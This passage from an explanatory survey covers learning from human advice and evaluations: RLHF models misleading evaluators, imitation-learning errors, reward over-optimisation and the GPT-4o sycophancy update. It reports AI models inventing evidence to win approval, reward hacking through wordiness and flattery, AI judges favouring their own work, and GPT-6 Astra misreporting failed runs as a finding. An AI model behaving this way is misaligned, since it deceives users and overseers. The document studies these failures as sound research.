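The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

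Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the later one. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the trouble came from the judgements behind the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

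Both versions of the model invented evidence for wrong answers, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes nonsense and the arguments could switch sides halfway through. After RLHF, the model argued consistently and gave convincing statistics. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer of the small named functions that help a reader find a mistake. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, such a program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's wrong program passed 58% of them but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

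The time limit matters a great deal. Nobody can carefully read a 5,000-token passage, roughly 3,700 words, in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. They would surely have caught more errors with a whole afternoon. But many annotators and chatbot users spend less than three minutes on an answer.

The programming result is also indirect, because no human judgements went into that reward. The model earned it by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule matched human verdicts almost as well as people matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The models had only 7 billion parameters, and for models that small, being convincing may have been much easier than being right. A stronger model might earn more of its reward by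 giving correct answers, although its mistakes would also be harder to spot.

### Helping people judge

One remedy is to wait until the consequences are visible. A homeowner can judge a heating system better after a winter than from a drawing. *RLHS* (2025) applies this idea to RLHF by simulating the consequences of an answer, so that evaluators can judge with hindsight without having to wait. The simulation has to be accurate, or evaluators will be judging consequences that would not actually happen.

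Other methods give the evaluator an assistant. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, but people working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

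Breaking the work into parts can also help. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), non-experts had to repair programs written by a model. When the researchers divided each program into simpler pieces, the non-experts fixed a third more programs and worked 3.3 times as fast. This only works if the pieces can be judged separately. In a heating design, for example, each radiator may be fine by itself while the boiler is too small for all of them.

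A third approach is debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a passage that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Wen and colleagues' evaluators heard only one side, from a model trained to win their approval. In a debate, pointing out an invented statistic helps the other model win.

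These gains are large, but Wen and colleagues note that most studies of assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Help that catches ordinary bugs may miss the ones that remain after a model has learned what its evaluators look for.

### AI judges

If a model can help a person judge, a developer may be tempted to let the model judge alone. AI judges are fast, and they can use tools. *RLSR* (2025) points out that a judge that can run code may reliably check answers from a model that has to work them out by reasoning alone. The judge then has an advantage even if both are copies of the same model.

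When there is no exact check, an AI judge may agree with experts nearly as often as the experts agree with one another. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an undated note, reports that an automated grader agreed with human experts on complex work 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. But the GPT-5-based grader agreed less with people about work by other capable OpenAI models. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a human's. These easy cases raise the average, although accurate judging matters least for them.

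*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* measures favouritism by having a model score its own summary and another source's summary of the same article. If the model gives its own summary 3 points and the other 2, the other's normalised score is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4, where 0.5 would mean equal treatment. The model could also score its own summaries higher because they are better, so its scores need to be compared with human judgement. Carlos Fenollosa made such a comparison informally by grading student projects himself and then having a language model grade them. The model gave very high marks to poorly reasoned reports that students had evidently written with ChatGPT, because they were elegantly written. One teacher's experience is weak evidence, but it resembles what happened to Wen and colleagues' human evaluators.

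The problem persists with stronger models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None reached the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans. A model that can't recognise better work has no basis for revising its own, and if it acted as the judge in training, it would reward the habits that Epoch's staff marked down.

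An earlier round of the same project shows how this can happen with a factual mistake. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra, asked to grade the report, might well make the same mistake.

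### Goals for work that nobody can grade

The homeowner who can neither design a heating system nor judge one on paper can still give advice. They can say that the bedrooms should reach 19 degrees, that the work must cost less than £8,000 and that nobody may drill through the front wall. Demonstrations and detailed corrections fail once the task is beyond the person, but people can often still set goals and limits, because these describe the result they want rather than how to get it. They can also state general principles, such as "tell me when you are unsure", which developers can build into training.

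Writing down what you want is also a kind of production. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this point about language models that have to list all the acceptable answers to a task. Models can apply a specification by judging what already exists, but they have to generate one from scratch, and they leave out acceptable answers without flagging the omissions. People probably have the same trouble. The homeowner may not think to mention noise until a pump starts up beside the bed. Showing them finished designs, or letting them hear the pump, would bring out wishes they hadn't listed, so evaluation can fill gaps in the advice.

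Someone must also check whether the learner followed the advice. The homeowner can easily check the price and the front wall, and can measure the temperature of the bedrooms with a thermometer. Stating goals is valuable largely because it can turn one impossible judgement about a design into several easy ones. A principle such as "make the design safe" doesn't help in this way, because judging whether the assistant has obeyed it takes expertise that the homeowner lacks.

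*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is about work in which every important goal is like that. It examines a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on making AI systems safe. Much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge, so errors could go unnoticed even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Some arguments may be too hard for people to follow. In most fields, later research or a failure in practice exposes such mistakes, as a cold bedroom does with a bad heating design. But if developers release a dangerous AI system because a safety assessment was too optimistic, they may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

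## How does learning from advice fail in new situations?

Even people who do a task perfectly can only give advice about situations they meet or think of. For example, a delivery robot might learn from a hundred faultless trips down the middle of a corridor. Its own small errors will eventually leave it with a wheel scraping the wall, and none of those trips shows what to do then.

### How small mistakes compound

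Once a cloned policy controls a robot by itself, its actions determine which situations the robot meets next. If the robot steers slightly wrong, it ends up somewhere that few demonstrations cover, where it is more likely to steer wrong again, so its errors compound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore warns that a low error rate on demonstrations does not guarantee success when the robot acts.

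Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and the task takes 100 steps. If it recovers immediately from every mistake, it averages 100 × 0.01 = 1 bad step. If it never recovers from its first mistake, every later step is bad too. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, and summing this over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 bad steps. Over 200 steps, the average is 2 bad steps if the policy recovers and about 114 if it doesn't.

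Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bounds. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations the demonstrator reaches. The cloned policy's total cost then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

T²ε

With an error rate of 0.01%, the bound allows up to 1 extra bad step in a 100-step task and up to 4 in a 200-step task. Many tasks have fewer extra bad steps than the bound allows, but in some the number does grow with the square of the task's length.

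If the learner can recover, the bound is

uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a demonstrator could steer the robot off the wall within two steps, u is about 2 regardless of the corridor's length, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If touching the wall tips the robot over, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

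### Asking for advice where the learner goes wrong

To benefit from the bound with T, the learner has to make few errors in its own situations, and ordinary demonstrations do not train it for those. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects advice there:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recording.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
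3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in testing.

In early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps, which keeps a very poor policy from filling the data with situations a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track, with a person supplying the correct steering. A policy trained only to copy the person's ordinary driving did not improve with more demonstrations, because most of the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15.

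In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, where the expert had never been, while the DAgger version learned to get free. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program used its guess at one letter to help read the next, but a wrong guess left the image of the next letter unchanged, so errors had less chance to compound.

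DAgger still trains on advice by behavioural cloning, except that the situations come from the learner's behaviour instead of the expert's. Its success is therefore evidence that on-policy data helps, not that evaluations work better than demonstrations.

### When plain copying is enough

For years, the T² bound was a standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the dependence on the length of the task can vanish. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the cloned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

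8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the learner chooses from, n is the number of demonstrations and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose finishing the task earns 1 point, failing earns nothing, and the learner chooses from a million policies. With 1,400 demonstrations and 95% confidence, its success rate is within about 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 10 steps or 10,000.

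This requires several conditions:

- Training maximises the log probability of the expert's actions, as behavioural cloning usually does, instead of just counting wrong ones.
- The learner's possible policies include one that acts exactly like the expert.
- The total reward has a limit that does not grow with the length of the task. If every step can earn a point, the shortfall grows in proportion to T, though still not to T².
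- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, so a longer task does not mean more to learn.

The proof works because the learner and the expert see the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path therefore equals the chance that they disagree somewhere along it, and training directly reduces that chance. Longer demonstrations also contain more examples of the same rule, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer, whereas the calculation with 37 bad steps kept it fixed at 1%.

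In Foster and colleagues' experiments, longer episodes did not make imitation worse in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but they did when the task was to close brackets in the right order, because longer strings needed a more complex policy. The researchers gave each learner the same type of neural network as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

They also prove that, under these conditions, querying the expert during learning cannot guarantee better results in general, but they still expect it to help in particular cases. For example, an expert's first move may follow a complicated pattern that matters little because the next move can easily fix any error. Behavioural cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger only has to learn the fix.

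Human teachers often don't meet the conditions under which advice keeps errors from compounding. Someone guiding a robot may see or feel things that its sensors miss, in which case no policy available to the robot matches the teacher's. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) cites work showing that errors can compound again in such cases.

Human experts also make mistakes, and longer demonstrations are less likely to be free of them. If an expert makes a random mistake on 5% of steps, about 1 in 170 demonstrations of 100 steps has no mistakes, compared with about 1 in 28,500 demonstrations of 200 steps. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of demonstrations needed to match what the expert would have done without mistakes can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can ask the same unreliable expert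 about the situations it gets into, the number grows at most with the square of the length.

Robots have a further problem because a copied steering angle is never exactly right, so the learner leaves the expert's path at the first step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which small disturbances die away by themselves, yet the errors of any smooth, predictable learner grow exponentially. In a simulation of one such task, sending no commands eventually worked better than every trained policy. Policies that committed to several actions at a time did better than ones that chose one at a time. These tasks are worst cases, though, and Foster and colleagues' simulated walker, which also had continuous actions, coped with longer walks.

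### Taking over from a robot

DAgger requires a lot of human effort. Twenty rounds of the kart game produced about 20,000 images to label with the correct steering. Labelling is also unnatural, because the person has to say how they would steer a kart that does not respond to them. On a real robot, someone also has to let a poor policy put the robot in bad situations.

Many robotics teams therefore let a person decide when to step in. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes this for a robot that folds clothes. An operator watches and takes control only when the robot's state becomes unsafe, unstable or clearly worse than it should be, then performs the task normally. The robot later trains on what the operator did. How often the operator steps in also shows whether the robot needs more training.

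Someone still has to watch all the time. In *Reward-DAgger* (2026), the robot asks for help when a reward model estimates that it is making too little progress. It rarely asked during attempts that were going well, whereas two earlier methods often did, especially in early rounds.

Any extra training data might help a robot, so a fair test has to keep the amount of data the same. *DreamVLA* (2026) does this in simulation, with a program as the expert and 100 test runs per task.

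| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert trajectories | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 expert trajectories | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| 200 expert trajectories and 600 from three DAgger rounds | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Quadrupling the number of ordinary demonstrations barely changed success, but the same amount of data from situations the learner itself encountered raised it on every task.

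People's corrections also produce large gains on real robots, although most of these results lack such a control:

- In *Recova* (2026), training on DAgger data raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Adding skills for recovering from failures raised average success to 87.5%.
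- In *FlowDAgger* (2026), ten correction episodes raised success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%. Retraining the whole model reached 63%, so the algorithm mattered as well as the advice.
- In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot that folded boxes and hung up jackets got 6.8% of the way through its tasks on average, then 50.7% after one round of corrections and 79.8% after two. Each round took it further into the task, where people could correct later mistakes. Training only on the parts that people controlled gave 69.8%.

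The most useful correction can take longer than the quickest way to finish the job. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), operators first moved the robot back to a familiar position and then showed it the correct action. Moving back undoes some progress, but it is easier to learn than fixing an unfamiliar situation, and it gives the robot another try. Ordinary demonstrations seldom include this kind of recovery. Hu and colleagues found recoveries in under 4% of episodes in a 1% sample of a widely used robot dataset.

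With five hours of data, Hu and colleagues' robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Other researchers had needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75% on a similar task. The robots and models differed, so the comparison on Hu and colleagues' own robot is a better guide. On that robot, the method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations and also outperformed corrections without the step back.

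Corrections also have limits. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) say in *π∗0.6* that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. They therefore combined corrections with reinforcement learning from labels of success and failure. This more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. *BEE* (2026) finds that people's corrections are consistent for some parts of a movement and variable for others. A robot that followed people's corrections closely only where they were consistent succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

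### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict the demonstrator's actions well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. This predicts the demonstrations well, but when the policy drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy never starts braking. If the dashboard is hidden, the policy has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

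Giving the learner more information can therefore make it worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which one driving policy received the car's recent positions and another did not. The policy with the history predicted new demonstrations better, but covered about half the distance and crashed nearly twice as often. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of this mistake, in which the policy repeats its previous action. A driver who is braking is usually still braking a fraction of a second later, so repetition predicts most of the data but fails at the moments that matter, when the driver starts or stops.

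More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because the light comes on with the brake in all of them. The learner needs a case where it should brake but the light is off, such as when a pedestrian is ahead. DAgger eventually produces such cases, because a car that brakes only when the light is already on will run into them.

De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act with any combination of its inputs hidden, which gives many versions of the policy that rely on different cues. They then ask the expert about the situations in which the versions disagree most, and this took far fewer questions than DAgger. If no expert is available, they run the versions and compare their rewards, so evaluation can identify which cue the advice depended on.

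People can also show the learner what they were paying attention to. *GABRIL* (2025) steers the policy towards the relevant parts of the image using recordings of where the demonstrator looked. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports the same confusion in reward functions learned from comparisons, so the problem is not unique to advice.

### Instructions for one case and descriptions for many

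An instruction can leave a learner as unprepared for new situations as a demonstration can. In Sumers and colleagues' 2020 robot game, descriptions of what was valuable helped more on new levels than commands did. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) then tested when each kind of advice is more useful. Participants guided tourists picking mushrooms. Green was worth 2 points, blue −2, spots 1 and stripes −1, while red and solid colouring were worth nothing. Each patch contained three of the nine possible mushrooms.

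Suppose the best mushroom in the first patch is the spotted red one, and the guide tells the tourist to take it. The tourist earns 1 point. A new patch has a one-in-three chance of containing another spotted red mushroom, and without one the tourist picks at random, so the tourist averages 0.25 points there. If the guide instead says that green is worth 2, the tourist averages about 1.3 points in new patches, even if the first patch had no green mushrooms. The highest possible average is 1.75.

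In the experiment, each tourist visited one patch that the participant could see, followed by zero, one or three that nobody could see. Participants chose an instruction or a description from menus. Excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks left 2,772 messages from 99 participants. People mostly gave instructions when the tourist was visiting only the visible patch and descriptions when there were others to come, so they evidently understood that instructions transfer badly.

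Part of the problem is how the learner uses the instruction. Simulated tourists who took the messages literally averaged 0.79 points in new patches. Others inferred which point values would have made the message a sensible choice, without knowing how many patches the participant had in mind, and averaged 0.94. If a guide picks out the spotted red mushroom when a solid red one is beside it, for example, spots are probably good. The gain over literal tourists came entirely from instructions, which became worth 0.42 points more on average, while descriptions became worth 0.07 less. The messages also helped tourists who then learned by trial and error. Over 25 choices, they fell 9.6 points short of the best possible total, compared with 12.1 for those without advice.

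The experiment made descriptions unusually easy to give. Participants could look up what every feature was worth, and the simulated tourists interpreted each word correctly. Real users have to work out what they care about and put it into words, and they may describe it too broadly. Someone who sees a draft email to their plumber and says "I don't like long emails" may still want to send their landlord a detailed one, but an assistant that takes the remark literally will shorten that email too.

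## How does learning from evaluations fail in new situations?

A reward model learns from the drafts that people rated, so its scores for other drafts are guesses. Unfamiliar drafts can appear because people's requests change. For example, people who used to ask the writing assistant for emails to tradespeople might start asking for letters of condolence, while the reward model still gives its highest scores to two brisk sentences. Training also changes what the assistant writes, so even if the requests stay the same, it may end up answering them with emails unlike any that people rated.

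Training on a reward model pushes the policy towards unfamiliar drafts, especially those whose scores are too high, whereas a policy trained to imitate a demonstrator departs from the demonstrator's behaviour by accident.

### How the score can rise while quality falls

Imagine that annotators compared emails to the plumber, and that most of the bad ones were too long. The reward model learned that shorter is better, which was true of nearly every draft it saw. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers, which could be these:

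- Draft A is short and asks for another day. Its true quality is 0.9.
- Draft B asks for another day after four paragraphs. Its true quality is 0.6.
- Draft C says only "Not Thursday". Its true quality is 0.4.

Before training, the policy writes A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% a bonus for extreme brevity. If only C earns the bonus, the scores are 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C.

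This reward model would do well in most tests. Given two different drafts from the starting policy, it picks the better one 92% of the time, because C is rare. RLHF then multiplies each draft's probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A lower λ means a weaker KL penalty.

| Setting | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
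| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B has almost disappeared, the policy can only raise its score by writing C more often. No person rates the new drafts during this stage, so nothing corrects the score for C. A developer who watched only the average score would choose the worst assistant in the table. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

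### The curves from 2022

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised the smaller models' scores using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

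The true reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, the gain in true reward was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors undo the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n sampling works best at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. The whole gain is gone at d = 4, although reaching that point would take about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

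Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model might score them higher even where length no longer helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Random errors alone would not necessarily cause the fall. If the errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated to quality, some answers would win by luck, but choosing higher-scoring answers would still raise the true reward on average.

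### What later work has added

DPO can also be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes wordiness, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary ways for policies to raise their scores without improving.

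Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of feedback. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K from the starting policy, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

In this model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, and comparisons help the policy find the best of the answers people have compared. The best of M draws from a bell curve improves only as √log M, so feedback has sharply diminishing returns. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Doubling the number of comparisons lets the policy move just 0.7 further in KL divergence before the lack of feedback limits it.

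Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For their smallest learned reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for √log M specifically. They selected or reweighted finished answers rather than training a policy.

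True quality can rise and then fall during optimization against a reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on which answers the reward model's errors favour. A reward model that scores every answer 10 points too high is badly wrong about each one, but it still ranks them correctly.

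### Accurate comparisons, wrong reward

Developers normally check a reward model on comparisons it has not seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this check can reveal little. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward function. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

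| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward functions scored the bad behaviour higher than good behaviour, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm was not the cause. In the reaching task, for instance, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, compared with 3.4 for the good policy.

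The robot that should have reached for a target instead folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data, and the robot spun far faster than anything in the comparisons. In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a shorter distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes it, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head. As with the stairs on every warehouse route, the training data didn't contain the variation needed to tell the two explanations apart.

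Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching but didn't help with feeding, where the reward model was misusing a relevant input.

The robot also did badly when the reward model had no data about the food itself. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% for a similar set-up with complete information. This failure resembles that of the cloned driver that learned to brake when the dashboard light was on, but here the mistake was in the reward function, which the policy optimized efficiently.

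### Unfamiliar requests and wording

Changes in the world affect the tuned policy as well as the reward model. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models tuned on prompts from one period, user group or region with models tuned on prompts that matched the test. When the user group or region differed, the mismatched models lost 88% of comparisons and won at most 2%. When only the period differed, they lost 44% and won 37%.

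*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test for reward models in which about 70% of the prompts are unpublished messages from real chatbot users. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Unfamiliar prompts can't explain the whole drop, because most of the new questions have one right answer out of four instead of two, so random guessing scores 25% on them rather than 50%.

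Malik and colleagues found more direct evidence by training the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Reasonably good reward models produced similar policies, as long as they matched the training set-up. The policy did significantly worse when it and the reward model came from different base models, or when the two were trained on different prompts. Some reward models with top benchmark scores often did not improve the policy.

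People also want different things from the same request. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave reward models four answers in different styles and a prompt that fitted only one. For example, a terse, formal answer fitted a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a chatty one fitted a request to explain it to teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer from a pair 70% of the time. The best score for picking it from all four was 49%. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, so the figures may differ for real users.

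Rewording alone can change how a reward model ranks answers. In *RMGAP*, the reward model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked four answers in the same order across three paraphrases only 58% of the time. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that 21 of 26 reward models became unreliable when the wording or style changed but the meaning did not. Reward models for robots have the same problem, although *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that models built specifically to give rewards were much more consistent than general-purpose ones.

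### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its existing reward signals.

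Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

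OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account is more cautious, noting that the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the update's changes, which had looked helpful separately, may have caused the problem together. OpenAI believed that they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the new reward, so we don't know how much it contributed.

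It is also unclear whether this was over-optimisation of the kind Gao and colleagues measured. If users did enjoy the flattery, a reward that predicted their clicks perfectly would also have scored it highly. The mistake would then be treating a click as a measure of what is good for the user, much as annotators can approve a convincing wrong answer, and collecting more of the same clicks would not fix it. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and test for sycophancy before releases.

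### Rating the new behaviour

When the reward model is wrong about new drafts, developers can have people compare the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and repeat. Like DAgger in learning from advice, these on-policy ratings supply human judgement in the situations that the learner now reaches. In the plumber example, if a few people compared "Not Thursday" with draft A, retraining on their ratings would soon lower the score of "Not Thursday".

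Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated RLHF on small models, with a larger reward model in place of people. After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the true reward below its starting level. After four rounds, the true reward stayed above that level even when the policy had moved just as far from its starting point. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the most reliable approach, because a policy that had already over-optimised often could not recover. Most methods gained little after the third round, and slight over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

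Over 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of their reaching robot's latest behaviour, but its policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model stayed accurate on test comparisons. This may be because a low rating, unlike a DAgger expert's advice, only rules out one behaviour, so the policy can switch to another that the reward model overrates.

### Limiting the damage between ratings

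One option is a stronger KL penalty. In the plumber example, λ = 0.1 gives a better assistant than λ = 0.02, but a developer can see this only by measuring true quality. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The penalty gave no better true reward at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. When Tien and colleagues penalised behaviour unlike the training data, the robot did even worse, because the penalty gave it something else to exploit.

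A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on a proxy score for legal reasoning. The model's accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. By the end, 141 of 320 test answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

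Developers can also train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but if they all learned from comparisons in which shorter emails won, they may all overrate "Not Thursday". In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was hardly better than using the latest one. Taking the lowest score worked better with larger reward models, and by the fourth round it came close to retraining on all the comparisons.

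A related approach is to lower the reward model's scores when they are uncertain. If the score for draft C is 0.64 but could be off by 0.3, and the score for draft A is 0.54 but could be off by only 0.05, a cautious learner compares 0.34 with 0.49 and chooses A. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that this pessimism can succeed where a plain estimate fails, if the comparisons cover the right kinds of answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version that treats the reward model as uncertain throughout training. However, the uncertainty is hard to estimate accurately. Tien and colleagues' reward models gave confident but wrong scores to behaviour that was missing from their training data, and a learner that marks down everything unfamiliar can't improve much on its starting policy.

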